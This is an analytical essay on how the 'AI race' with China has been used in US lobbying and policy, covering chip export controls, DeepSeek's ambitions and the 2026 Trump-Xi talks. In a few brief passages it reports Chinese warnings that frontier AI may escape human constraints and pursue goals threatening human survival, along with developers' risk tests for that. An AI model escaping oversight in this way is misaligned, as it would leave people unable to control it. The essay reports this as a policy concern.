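The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had military contracts and stood to gain from a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Other technology companies have cited the rivalry with China when asking for lighter regulation, freer use of copyrighted text, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales. Some of them surely believe what they say. Officials also had their own reasons to worry about China, so even when a company got the policy it wanted, its warnings about a race may have had little to do with the decision.

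*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest study of this lobbying. It traces how technology companies have used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu draws on the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing advertisements, testimony to Congress, submissions to government, donations, officials' previous jobs, press reports and interviews with China specialists. Such sources rarely show why an official acted.

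Liu discloses that the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist, and has funded two research centres that, in Liu's account, helped to shape President Biden's chip policy. Her criticism of that policy therefore goes against the funder's apparent interests. Readers may want to check her criticism of companies that cite China to fight safety laws more carefully, because it does not go against those interests.

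### Facebook and the Pentagon

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. The US government did not provide the money, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft.

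Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the rivalry for a different purpose in April 2018, to warn the Senate against some kinds of regulation. He was testifying because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. Asked what legislation might help, he said that sensitive features such as facial recognition should require special consent, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* gives the full answer, which is milder than the short quotation suggests because he also accepted one rule.

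A photographer also photographed Zuckerberg's private notes. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, his prepared defence was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies" (Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018)). The notes do not show that he disbelieved this, but he had spent years courting Beijing, and Facebook had reportedly developed censorship software in the hope of entering China. The Federal Trade Commission sued anyway in December 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

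Defence contractors had a more receptive audience at the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already citing China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a bigger AI budget, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer links the two companies' warnings about China to contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI.

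The dates make this link look weaker. Scale AI won its deal in January 2022, a year and a half before Wang told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was outspending the United States on military AI. Palantir's $10 billion figure is the ceiling of a 2025 Army agreement. The war in Ukraine had also given the Pentagon a powerful reason to buy software from companies like Palantir. The warnings may well have helped the companies, but the Pentagon already agreed with them.

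### Chip controls under Biden

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, reported that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and several other members worked for large technology companies. Its report called for more federal research funding, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

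In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of such equipment to China. It also stopped Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling China their best AI chips, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. It is unclear how much the commission influenced these decisions, because the government had been moving in that direction for years. It restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how measures against particular firms grew into controls on a whole industry.

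The controls also hurt Nvidia, one of America's most valuable technology companies. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden's staff knew that the controls might damage its sales, and Biden had approved them by early 2022. Three weeks before they took effect, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The chip industry would hardly have chosen these controls if it had been directing policy.

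People from the wider technology communities had more influence than the chip companies. *WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown's research centre CSET and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

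Most of these people did not work for companies, and some of their proposals cost companies money, so the term "industry influence" would be misleading. The officials were not simply acting on their own prior views either, since they had formed those views in research centres that a technology fortune helped to fund. *When the Chips are Down* calls such people "technology actors", a category broad enough to include both Matheny and Nvidia. The category is useful for describing a network, but working out who won requires treating Matheny and Nvidia separately.

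After ChatGPT appeared, the belief that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance became more important inside the Biden administration. *Axios* reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China", and Amadori and colleagues quote their remark that officials were "unusually blunt in private" about this. That month, Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world to protect what Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls a "decisive first-mover advantage". Despite its name, the rule did the opposite of what supporters of a diffusion race want. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, though Liu's article dates these to 2022. The belief in a race to AGI may well have shaped this last and widest version of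 the chip controls.

### The argument against regulation

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to tell legislators the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use. He did not mention China, though he may have had it in mind. Start-ups, universities and members of Congress had also raised other objections with him. A year later, he signed a milder AI safety law, SB 53.

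The argument failed more clearly in Washington. In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its head warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Congress was considering a ten-year ban on such laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But most of the 99 senators, though worried about China, also cared about children's safety, musicians' rights and the powers of their states.

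In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes alongside similar language from Google and Anthropic. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy it proposed, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

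The Trump administration's AI plan, released in July, promised quick permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI and fewer regulatory barriers, but did not mention copyright. OpenAI had cited China just as firmly on copyright as on the other issues. But publishers, authors and film studios opposed OpenAI on copyright, whereas the administration already wanted data centres and deregulation. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and called for American AI "dominance" three days later, so OpenAI was replying to a government that had already adopted the race narrative.

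DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the president was right to revoke it. R1 could not have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican Party had already promised it in its 2024 platform.

Witnesses in Congress have also made an argument about China that conflicts with this one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that "AI nationalism" was among the participants' shared assumptions. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators there against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". His warning implies that China regulates AI too heavily. If so, Chinese companies are also held back by regulation, and the United States has less need to drop its own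 rules to keep up with them.

Money and appointments are harder to evaluate than arguments. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but together that was only about 2.5 per cent of the $239 million it raised. Appointments probably matter more. Trump's adviser David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Companies don't need to lobby officials who already agree with them, and in such cases industry influence can't be separated from the officials' prior views. Companies have also begun trying to influence who gets elected. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that help China gain "global AI superiority".

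### Why Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chips

Anthropic and Nvidia both tell Washington that America has to stay ahead of China, but Anthropic argues that this means keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that it means letting American companies sell them there. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia makes money selling chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. The companies also disagree about how soon the contest will be over and what China will do if it cannot buy the chips.

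Suppose Chinese factories can make 10 units of AI computing power this year, and American companies could sell China another 10 units every year. If American companies sell the chips, Chinese customers have less reason to buy local ones, and local production grows by 20 per cent a year. Without those sales, it grows by 40 per cent. With these illustrative numbers, China would add the following amounts of computing power.

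| Year | United States sells | United States refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 4 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 31 | 38 |
| 6 | 35 | 54 |

Refusing to sell chips to China keeps it short of them for the first three years. From the fifth year, China adds clearly more computing power each year than it would have with American sales, and by the end of the sixth its total is slightly larger too. Someone who expects AGI within three years and thinks the first country to build it will keep its lead should refuse to sell, while someone who expects a commercial contest lasting decades should sell.

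The answer also depends on how much refusing to sell American chips to China helps Chinese chipmakers. If a refusal raises their growth only from 20 to 25 per cent, China gets fewer new chips each year than it would with American sales, until the eighth year. If Beijing would support its own chipmakers just as strongly either way, American sales only add to China's supply.

Experts disagree about whether export controls have contained Chinese innovation or spurred it. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the Biden administration's controls at least as likely to have spurred it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, sees signs that the controls are working and rejects the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China is "nanoseconds behind". Both men have a stake in the dispute, since McGuire is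 defending a policy of the administration he served and Huang wants to sell chips. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) takes a position between theirs. It supports a ban on sales to China's military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) explicitly makes the case for selling conditional on superintelligence being far off. Its assessment in February was that AI progress had reached a plateau. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI systems were speeding up AI research across the industry. By the paper's own reasoning, the case for controls is now considerably stronger than it was in February.

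The Trump administration chose to sell AI chips abroad. It scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and in December Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. David Sacks said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That victory would last only if customers found it hard to switch. Lawfare notes that AI products show few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. The argument is stronger for Nvidia's chips, because developers have spent years writing software for them.

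Nvidia and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for this policy. But Krishnan had described the idea of imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong", and an official who believes that has little reason to block chip sales, even without lobbying. To tell whether lobbying or this belief explains the policy, a researcher would want to know what Trump's advisers thought about chip exports before Nvidia first spoke to them.

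### Belief and tactics

People who benefit from a claim may still believe it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that defence start-ups and their investors are mostly thinking about profit, but says the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a "deep conviction" that AI is a winner-take-all game. Early writings are useful evidence of belief because the two men had less to sell at the time, but the intelligence official's opinion of Altman's 2017 claim shows that such evidence is not conclusive.

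Actions that cost people money are a better sign of what they believe. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, and Amodei has kept asking for chip controls opposed by major technology companies, including Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Zuckerberg's record suggests less conviction, since he tried for years to enter the Chinese market and began calling Chinese companies a threat when Congress was considering how to regulate his own. Soon after warning that the free world had to build far more computing power, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Betting on his forecast suggests that he believes it, but it also gives him a financial reason to persuade others.

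Writers disagree about who promotes the race narrative most. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* names the technology industry and the American defence establishment as its loudest supporters. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, gives more weight to state actors and policy commentators, who see AI as vital to national security. Part of the disagreement arises because people like Schmidt, who ran Google and then a government commission, can be counted as either industry or state actors.

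For most of these policies, it is easier to show that the race argument gave people a respectable reason for what they already wanted than that it changed their minds. The argument still influences debate, because opponents of deregulation then have to explain why they are willing to let China win, even if the rule they defend would cost companies very little. At a 2025 congressional hearing on AI, for example, one speaker called for America to beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

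### Japan's Fifth Generation project

American computer scientists had warned of a foreign AI programme before. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason with stored knowledge as well as calculate. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry, and proposed an American national centre for knowledge technology. Feigenbaum had pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them. Like AI executives today, he understood the technology, believed in it and could profit from a national effort to develop it.

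The United States responded on a large scale. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent around $1 billion on it over the next decade. American computer companies formed a joint research firm called MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed competition law for such ventures.

The book helped make the threat famous, but it did not start either programme. The companies behind MCC first met in February 1982, and DARPA was planning its initiative that year, before the book came out. Japan's announcements are a more likely cause, though DARPA's managers had wanted to build such machines anyway. They cited the Japanese project when asking Congress for money, much as OpenAI later cited China in its lobbying.

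Japan's project ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel computers, but cheaper commercial machines had caught up, few companies wanted the project's software, and the ministry gave the software away. DARPA did not get the thinking machines it had planned either, although its money did help parallel computing and speech recognition. It cut back on AI in the late 1980s, around the time the market for expert systems collapsed.

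Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan was trying to lead but wrong about how much it would achieve. This is a reason to ask advocates of racing for separate evidence of what China is trying to do and how much it is likely to achieve. Today's warnings may still be right, because AI now does much of what people only promised in 1983, and Chinese models already compete with American ones.

### Can talk of a race start one?

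Before most of this lobbying took place, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that race rhetoric could be dangerous even without a real race. If each side believes the other is rushing, it has a reason to rush too, to neglect safety and to treat offers of cooperation as naive. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not claim that the rhetoric was baseless, since companies were competing for researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, and thought researchers could help. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise warned that the arms-race narrative was creating new risks.

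The existence of a race is not enough to show that talk of a race helped cause it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. If he is right, the talk may have helped cause the race between the superpowers, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted, or the superpowers may have started competing for the usual reasons while people happened to be talking about it.

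There is some direct evidence of the effect they feared. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published the Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is racing for "global dominance". One Chinese participant told the group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI cooperation with two Chinese scientists, conservatives attacked him for consorting with Chinese officials. These are only two incidents, but both show race talk making it harder for people who favour cooperation to pursue it.

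China's reaction to the chip controls is a larger but more ambiguous piece of evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models and software. But they were responding to the loss of chips, which would have hurt them regardless of the language Washington used to explain it. Race talk is responsible for this reaction only to the extent that it caused the controls, and the U.S. government's earlier measures against Huawei suggest that much of the policy would have happened without it.

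Other evidence counts against the idea that the race is self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. When Liu wrote in 2026, after nearly a decade of American warnings, China had not pooled its computing power for a national AGI project. The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The Japanese case is further evidence, since Japan did not respond to the American programmes with a bigger one of its own. But Japan was an ally that relied on American protection, so it had much less to fear from an American lead than China does.

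Rendall and colleagues still think China could feel forced to race if the narrative spreads. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a collection of Cambridge essays. Verity Harding, who directs the project that produced the essays, was DeepMind's first global head of policy, so not everyone with an industry background promotes the race.

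Since 2025, Trump has spoken of winning the race more bluntly than Biden did, but he has also let China buy better chips. This offers a rough test of whether Beijing responds mainly to American words or actions. If it responds mainly to actions, it should have become more willing to depend on American suppliers. Instead, Chinese regulators discouraged companies in 2025 from buying Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale. They may have been reacting to Trump's language, or the earlier controls may have convinced them that American supply could be cut off again. To tell which, researchers would need Chinese policy documents that explain the decision, to see whether they cite American speeches or export rules.

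## How developers in China, Europe and elsewhere see the contest

Americans have written most of the essays, petitions and lobbying papers about an AI race, but people in other countries talk about one too. Researchers interviewed 40 AI experts in the United States, China and Germany, from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society. They asked how the experts understood AI, what their organisations aimed to do and what they expected to happen next. They then identified which visions of the future recurred in each country and who was promoting them, and found a version of the race in all three.

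### The fear of being left behind

In Germany, officials, industry associations and campaign groups hoped well-made rules would help the country keep an important place in the world economy. They saw the United States and China as competitors, and some thought Germany could achieve little without the rest of Europe. In the United States, interviewees said government and industry were promoting a race for global dominance, often claiming that Europe regulates while America innovates. Chinese interviewees were proud of their country's ambitions but pessimistic about its chances. They worried about its dependence on foreign chips, state support that favours large companies, and investors who want quick returns.

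People often admired other countries for things they thought their own lacked. Chinese experts praised OpenAI as the kind of small, inventive team they thought China's system neglected, and saw the European Union's data protection law as a model. American supporters of the AI race saw the same law as a mistake to avoid. People in every country feared falling behind. That fear can be enough to keep a race going even if nobody expects the winner to dominate the world.

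On some questions, people's views depended more on their job than on their country. German academics described AI as a tool that people control, as did American academics, campaigners, journalists and some researchers at technology companies. These groups had more in common with each other than with people in their own countries who promoted an AI race. German industry and government wanted Germany to compete, but companies tended to ask for looser or more specific rules. Staff at American companies spoke of "AI" to the public but of particular models and functions to their colleagues.

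In China, the government's influence made such differences harder to see. The choice of interviewees hid them further, because the researchers found few independent groups working on AI there and journalists declined to be interviewed. The sample is also small, with 40 people spread over 13 combinations of country and sector, or about three for each. Many of the Americans were describing what they thought officials and companies believed, which is weaker evidence than those groups' own accounts.

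### Small developers in Finland and Singapore

For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (2023), Hautala and Heino deliberately chose two countries outside the main contest. Between autumn 2018 and summer 2019 they interviewed 35 people working on AI or robotics, about half in companies and half in universities. They asked them to describe the best, worst and most likely future.

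Participants who imagined the most extreme disaster, in which AI takes control and destroys humanity, mostly expected things to go well. Those who thought about economic power were the most pessimistic. They feared that a few huge corporations would own the data, direct the technology and leave many people without work, and many felt powerless to prevent it. Participants generally wanted governments to regulate AI, but some warned that limits on access to data would protect the companies that already had it. One Finnish founder disliked market concentration but said the best outcome for his own company would be for Google or another giant to buy it, which would have added slightly to the American lead.

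These interviews took place before ChatGPT, and the participants did not anticipate how fast AI would improve. The questions were about the future in general, not relations between states. But the most pessimistic participants feared private power, and someone with that fear may not feel much safer if American companies win.

### What European companies mean by sovereignty

*Technological sovereignty* is the usual European answer to dependence on foreign AI. A country has this sovereignty if no foreign company or government can withdraw the AI it relies on, change that AI without its consent or dictate the price. The country does not need to be the first to reach AGI or to make every component at home.

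Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, gave a cultural reason for Europe to compete in AI in a 2024 interview with the *New York Times*. He said that AI models shape how people understand the world, and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". He also compared talk of AGI to talk of creating God and said that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Mensch therefore wants Europe to compete without accepting the usual American view that AGI is the prize. Mistral lets customers run many of its models on their own machines, so they can keep using them even if the supplier or its government tries to cut them off. This became a stronger selling point in June 2026, when an American export order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

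Mistral still depends on the United States. Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, and its data centres use Nvidia's chips. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 2026), a Chinese survey of AI around the world, reports that Europe has to import 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia and that only 13 per cent of EU companies use AI. Electricity is another limit. Zhou reports that in April 2026 OpenAI suspended a data centre project in north-east England, where industrial power cost about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection could take three to eight years.

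Zhou also says that Europeans are adopting Chinese open models to rely less on American suppliers. A company that does this still depends on the Chinese developer to release new models, but nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded.

Europe's companies also disagree with some of its officials about whether regulation helps. In July 2025, Mensch and the heads of dozens of other companies asked the European Union to delay important parts of its AI Act for two years, arguing that unclear rules were holding European industry back in global competition. American companies make much the same argument about competition with China. By contrast, the German officials and campaigners in the interviews expected good rules to become one of Europe's advantages.

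### What Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors

In July 2026, a 42-page transcript spread across the Chinese internet. It appeared to record a private meeting in May between investors and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, Yao (2026) looked into where it came from. Software had transcribed the recording, an AI model had tidied the text, and nothing in it showed who was speaking. Yao could find neither the audio nor any public confirmation from DeepSeek.

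In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, Li and Wen (2026), two reporters from a Chinese business newspaper, obtained the transcript, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. Bloomberg Law had also reported in May that Liang was telling investors about his commitment to AGI and open models. The transcript's general message is therefore well supported, though individual sentences may contain errors.

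Liang said that DeepSeek works only on AGI and that its products are by-products of that work. He described progress as a staircase: step-by-step reasoning in 2025, agents in 2026, and next a model that keeps learning as it works. After that, he expects a model that can develop its own successor, and only then capable robots. He wants DeepSeek's next model to help with its own development because he sees that as the fastest route to AGI, according to remarks collected from several sources in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026).

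This is recursive self-improvement, and it is close to what American developers expect. Unlike many of them, Liang aims for AGI but evidently doesn't expect whoever builds it first to rule the world. He said that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep AI's benefits for themselves, and that he would be happy for DeepSeek to be one of many enormous AI companies.

Liang thought the gap between China and the United States came mainly from resources, since both drew on the same pool of talent. Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) summarises his estimate that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. He hoped to cut the gap to six months, then three.

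A simple calculation shows how hard that would be. Suppose the leaders' computing power grows fourfold each year, and an AI model's ability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. With equally efficient methods and a twentieth of the leaders' computing power, DeepSeek would be about 26 months behind.

| DeepSeek's lag | How efficient its methods must be, compared with the leaders' |
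|---|---|
| 26 months | Equal |
| 18 months | 2.5 times |
| 12 months | 5 times |
| 6 months | 10 times |
| 3 months | 14 times |

On these assumptions, Liang's estimate implies that DeepSeek is already 2.5 to 5 times as efficient as its American competitors, and his target would require it to become several times more efficient still. DeepSeek also publishes its models, so the Americans can copy whatever makes them efficient. It can learn from American models too, which may explain part of its apparent efficiency. The other way to close the gap is to get more chips, but Liang said that Chinese chipmakers could not yet produce enough.

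### Company ambitions and state plans

DeepSeek is not the only Chinese developer pursuing AGI. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and global expansion, and that other Chinese developers discuss recursive self-improvement with their shareholders. He thinks these developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on safety. He acknowledged that he takes their interest in AGI more seriously than most of his colleagues do.

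*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Like many American executives, Wu has a commercial reason for saying this, because Alibaba sells the computing power that such a project would need.

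The Chinese government's published plans focus on getting AI widely used. Under the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for full implementation of AI+ and a leading position in industrial uses of AI. A country could achieve all of this without building AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. But Sheehan said China's leaders now care about AI far more than about any other technology.

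In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued from this difference that the United States was not in a race to AGI with China. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was near, that its leaders had not made it a national target, and that China had nothing resembling a Manhattan Project. However, in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed.

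China's chip purchases may be better evidence of how it sees the contest than its plans are. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Yet DeepSeek complains of a shortage of computing power. Protecting domestic chipmakers even though this hurts DeepSeek makes more sense in a contest that lasts decades than in a short race to AGI, in which China would need every chip it could get.

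Other explanations include the fear of another American cut-off. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that same week. Bessent had an interest in describing Chinese chipmakers as years behind.

Company ambitions and state plans do affect each other. DeepSeek's investors include a national AI industry fund, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* (Lin, 2026). But Liang put in about 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round, more than any other investor. The state's stake shows that it wants DeepSeek to succeed. Officials telling DeepSeek to pursue AGI, or giving it other companies' chips to do so, would be much closer to what American warnings describe.

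Chinese researchers may also imagine AGI differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Each version relies on what its country has in abundance, factories in China and chips in the United States. Qian warns that each side may therefore fail to recognise what the other is building. DeepSeek doesn't fit her description well, since Liang expects software to improve itself before robots become capable.

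### Beijing's warning about superintelligence

On 16 November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The warning closely resembles those of American safety campaigners. Sheehan called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

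The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about poorer countries, which have few models and little influence over the rules, and about unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing AI development, but recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers think the essay expresses the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy.

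The remark was not isolated. In January the *People's Daily* had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In September, Beijing added loss of control to the risks covered by its AI safety framework. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests for extreme risks, and that DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Developers had published such reports for only 3.6 per cent of the 857 models in an analysis covering 2021 to September 2026.

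All of this shows growing concern that superintelligence is dangerous. American advocates of racing fear that China wants it as a weapon, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A government can worry about losing control of AI without trying to build the most powerful system first, and China's ruling party has an obvious reason to worry because it values control so highly. The concern could still lead to a race if Beijing decided that an American superintelligence was coming and that its own would be safer.

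### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, and neither meeting fit the narrative of an AI race. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump then told journalists that he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese work, because a country that is ahead should not open up to its rival (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

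Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar division. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent added that both wanted a human involved before any major military operation. China's official account was a single line about coordination, security risks and human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

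Xi gave up little by taking this position. A country that is behind benefits if the country in the lead accepts limits, and he did not publicly offer to slow Chinese development. Still, the talks weaken the argument, made by some Americans, that nothing can be done because Beijing would never discuss the risks.

The vocabulary of the talks also makes them easy to misread. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", but Beijing replied only that it "respects" his choice (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). In an official document, the term may therefore refer to AI in general rather than to machines far more capable than people.

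### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown

Thompson often hears people in the AI industry argue that the United States must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it cannot do so unless China does, and China will not. Many of them preface this by saying they are not experts on China.

In response to Amodei's September letter, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Beijing's more immediate worry was that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

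But two months later *Qiushi* printed a fear very similar to the one Beijing had dismissed, so the September response is poor evidence that Chinese officials think the danger is imaginary. In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University made the more specific objection that countries should not use AI governance to lock in an existing technological lead. Amodei's plan would do that, whereas the enforced tie in the AI Futures Project's Plan A largely would not. China might also reject a tie, but its reaction to Amodei does not show that it would.

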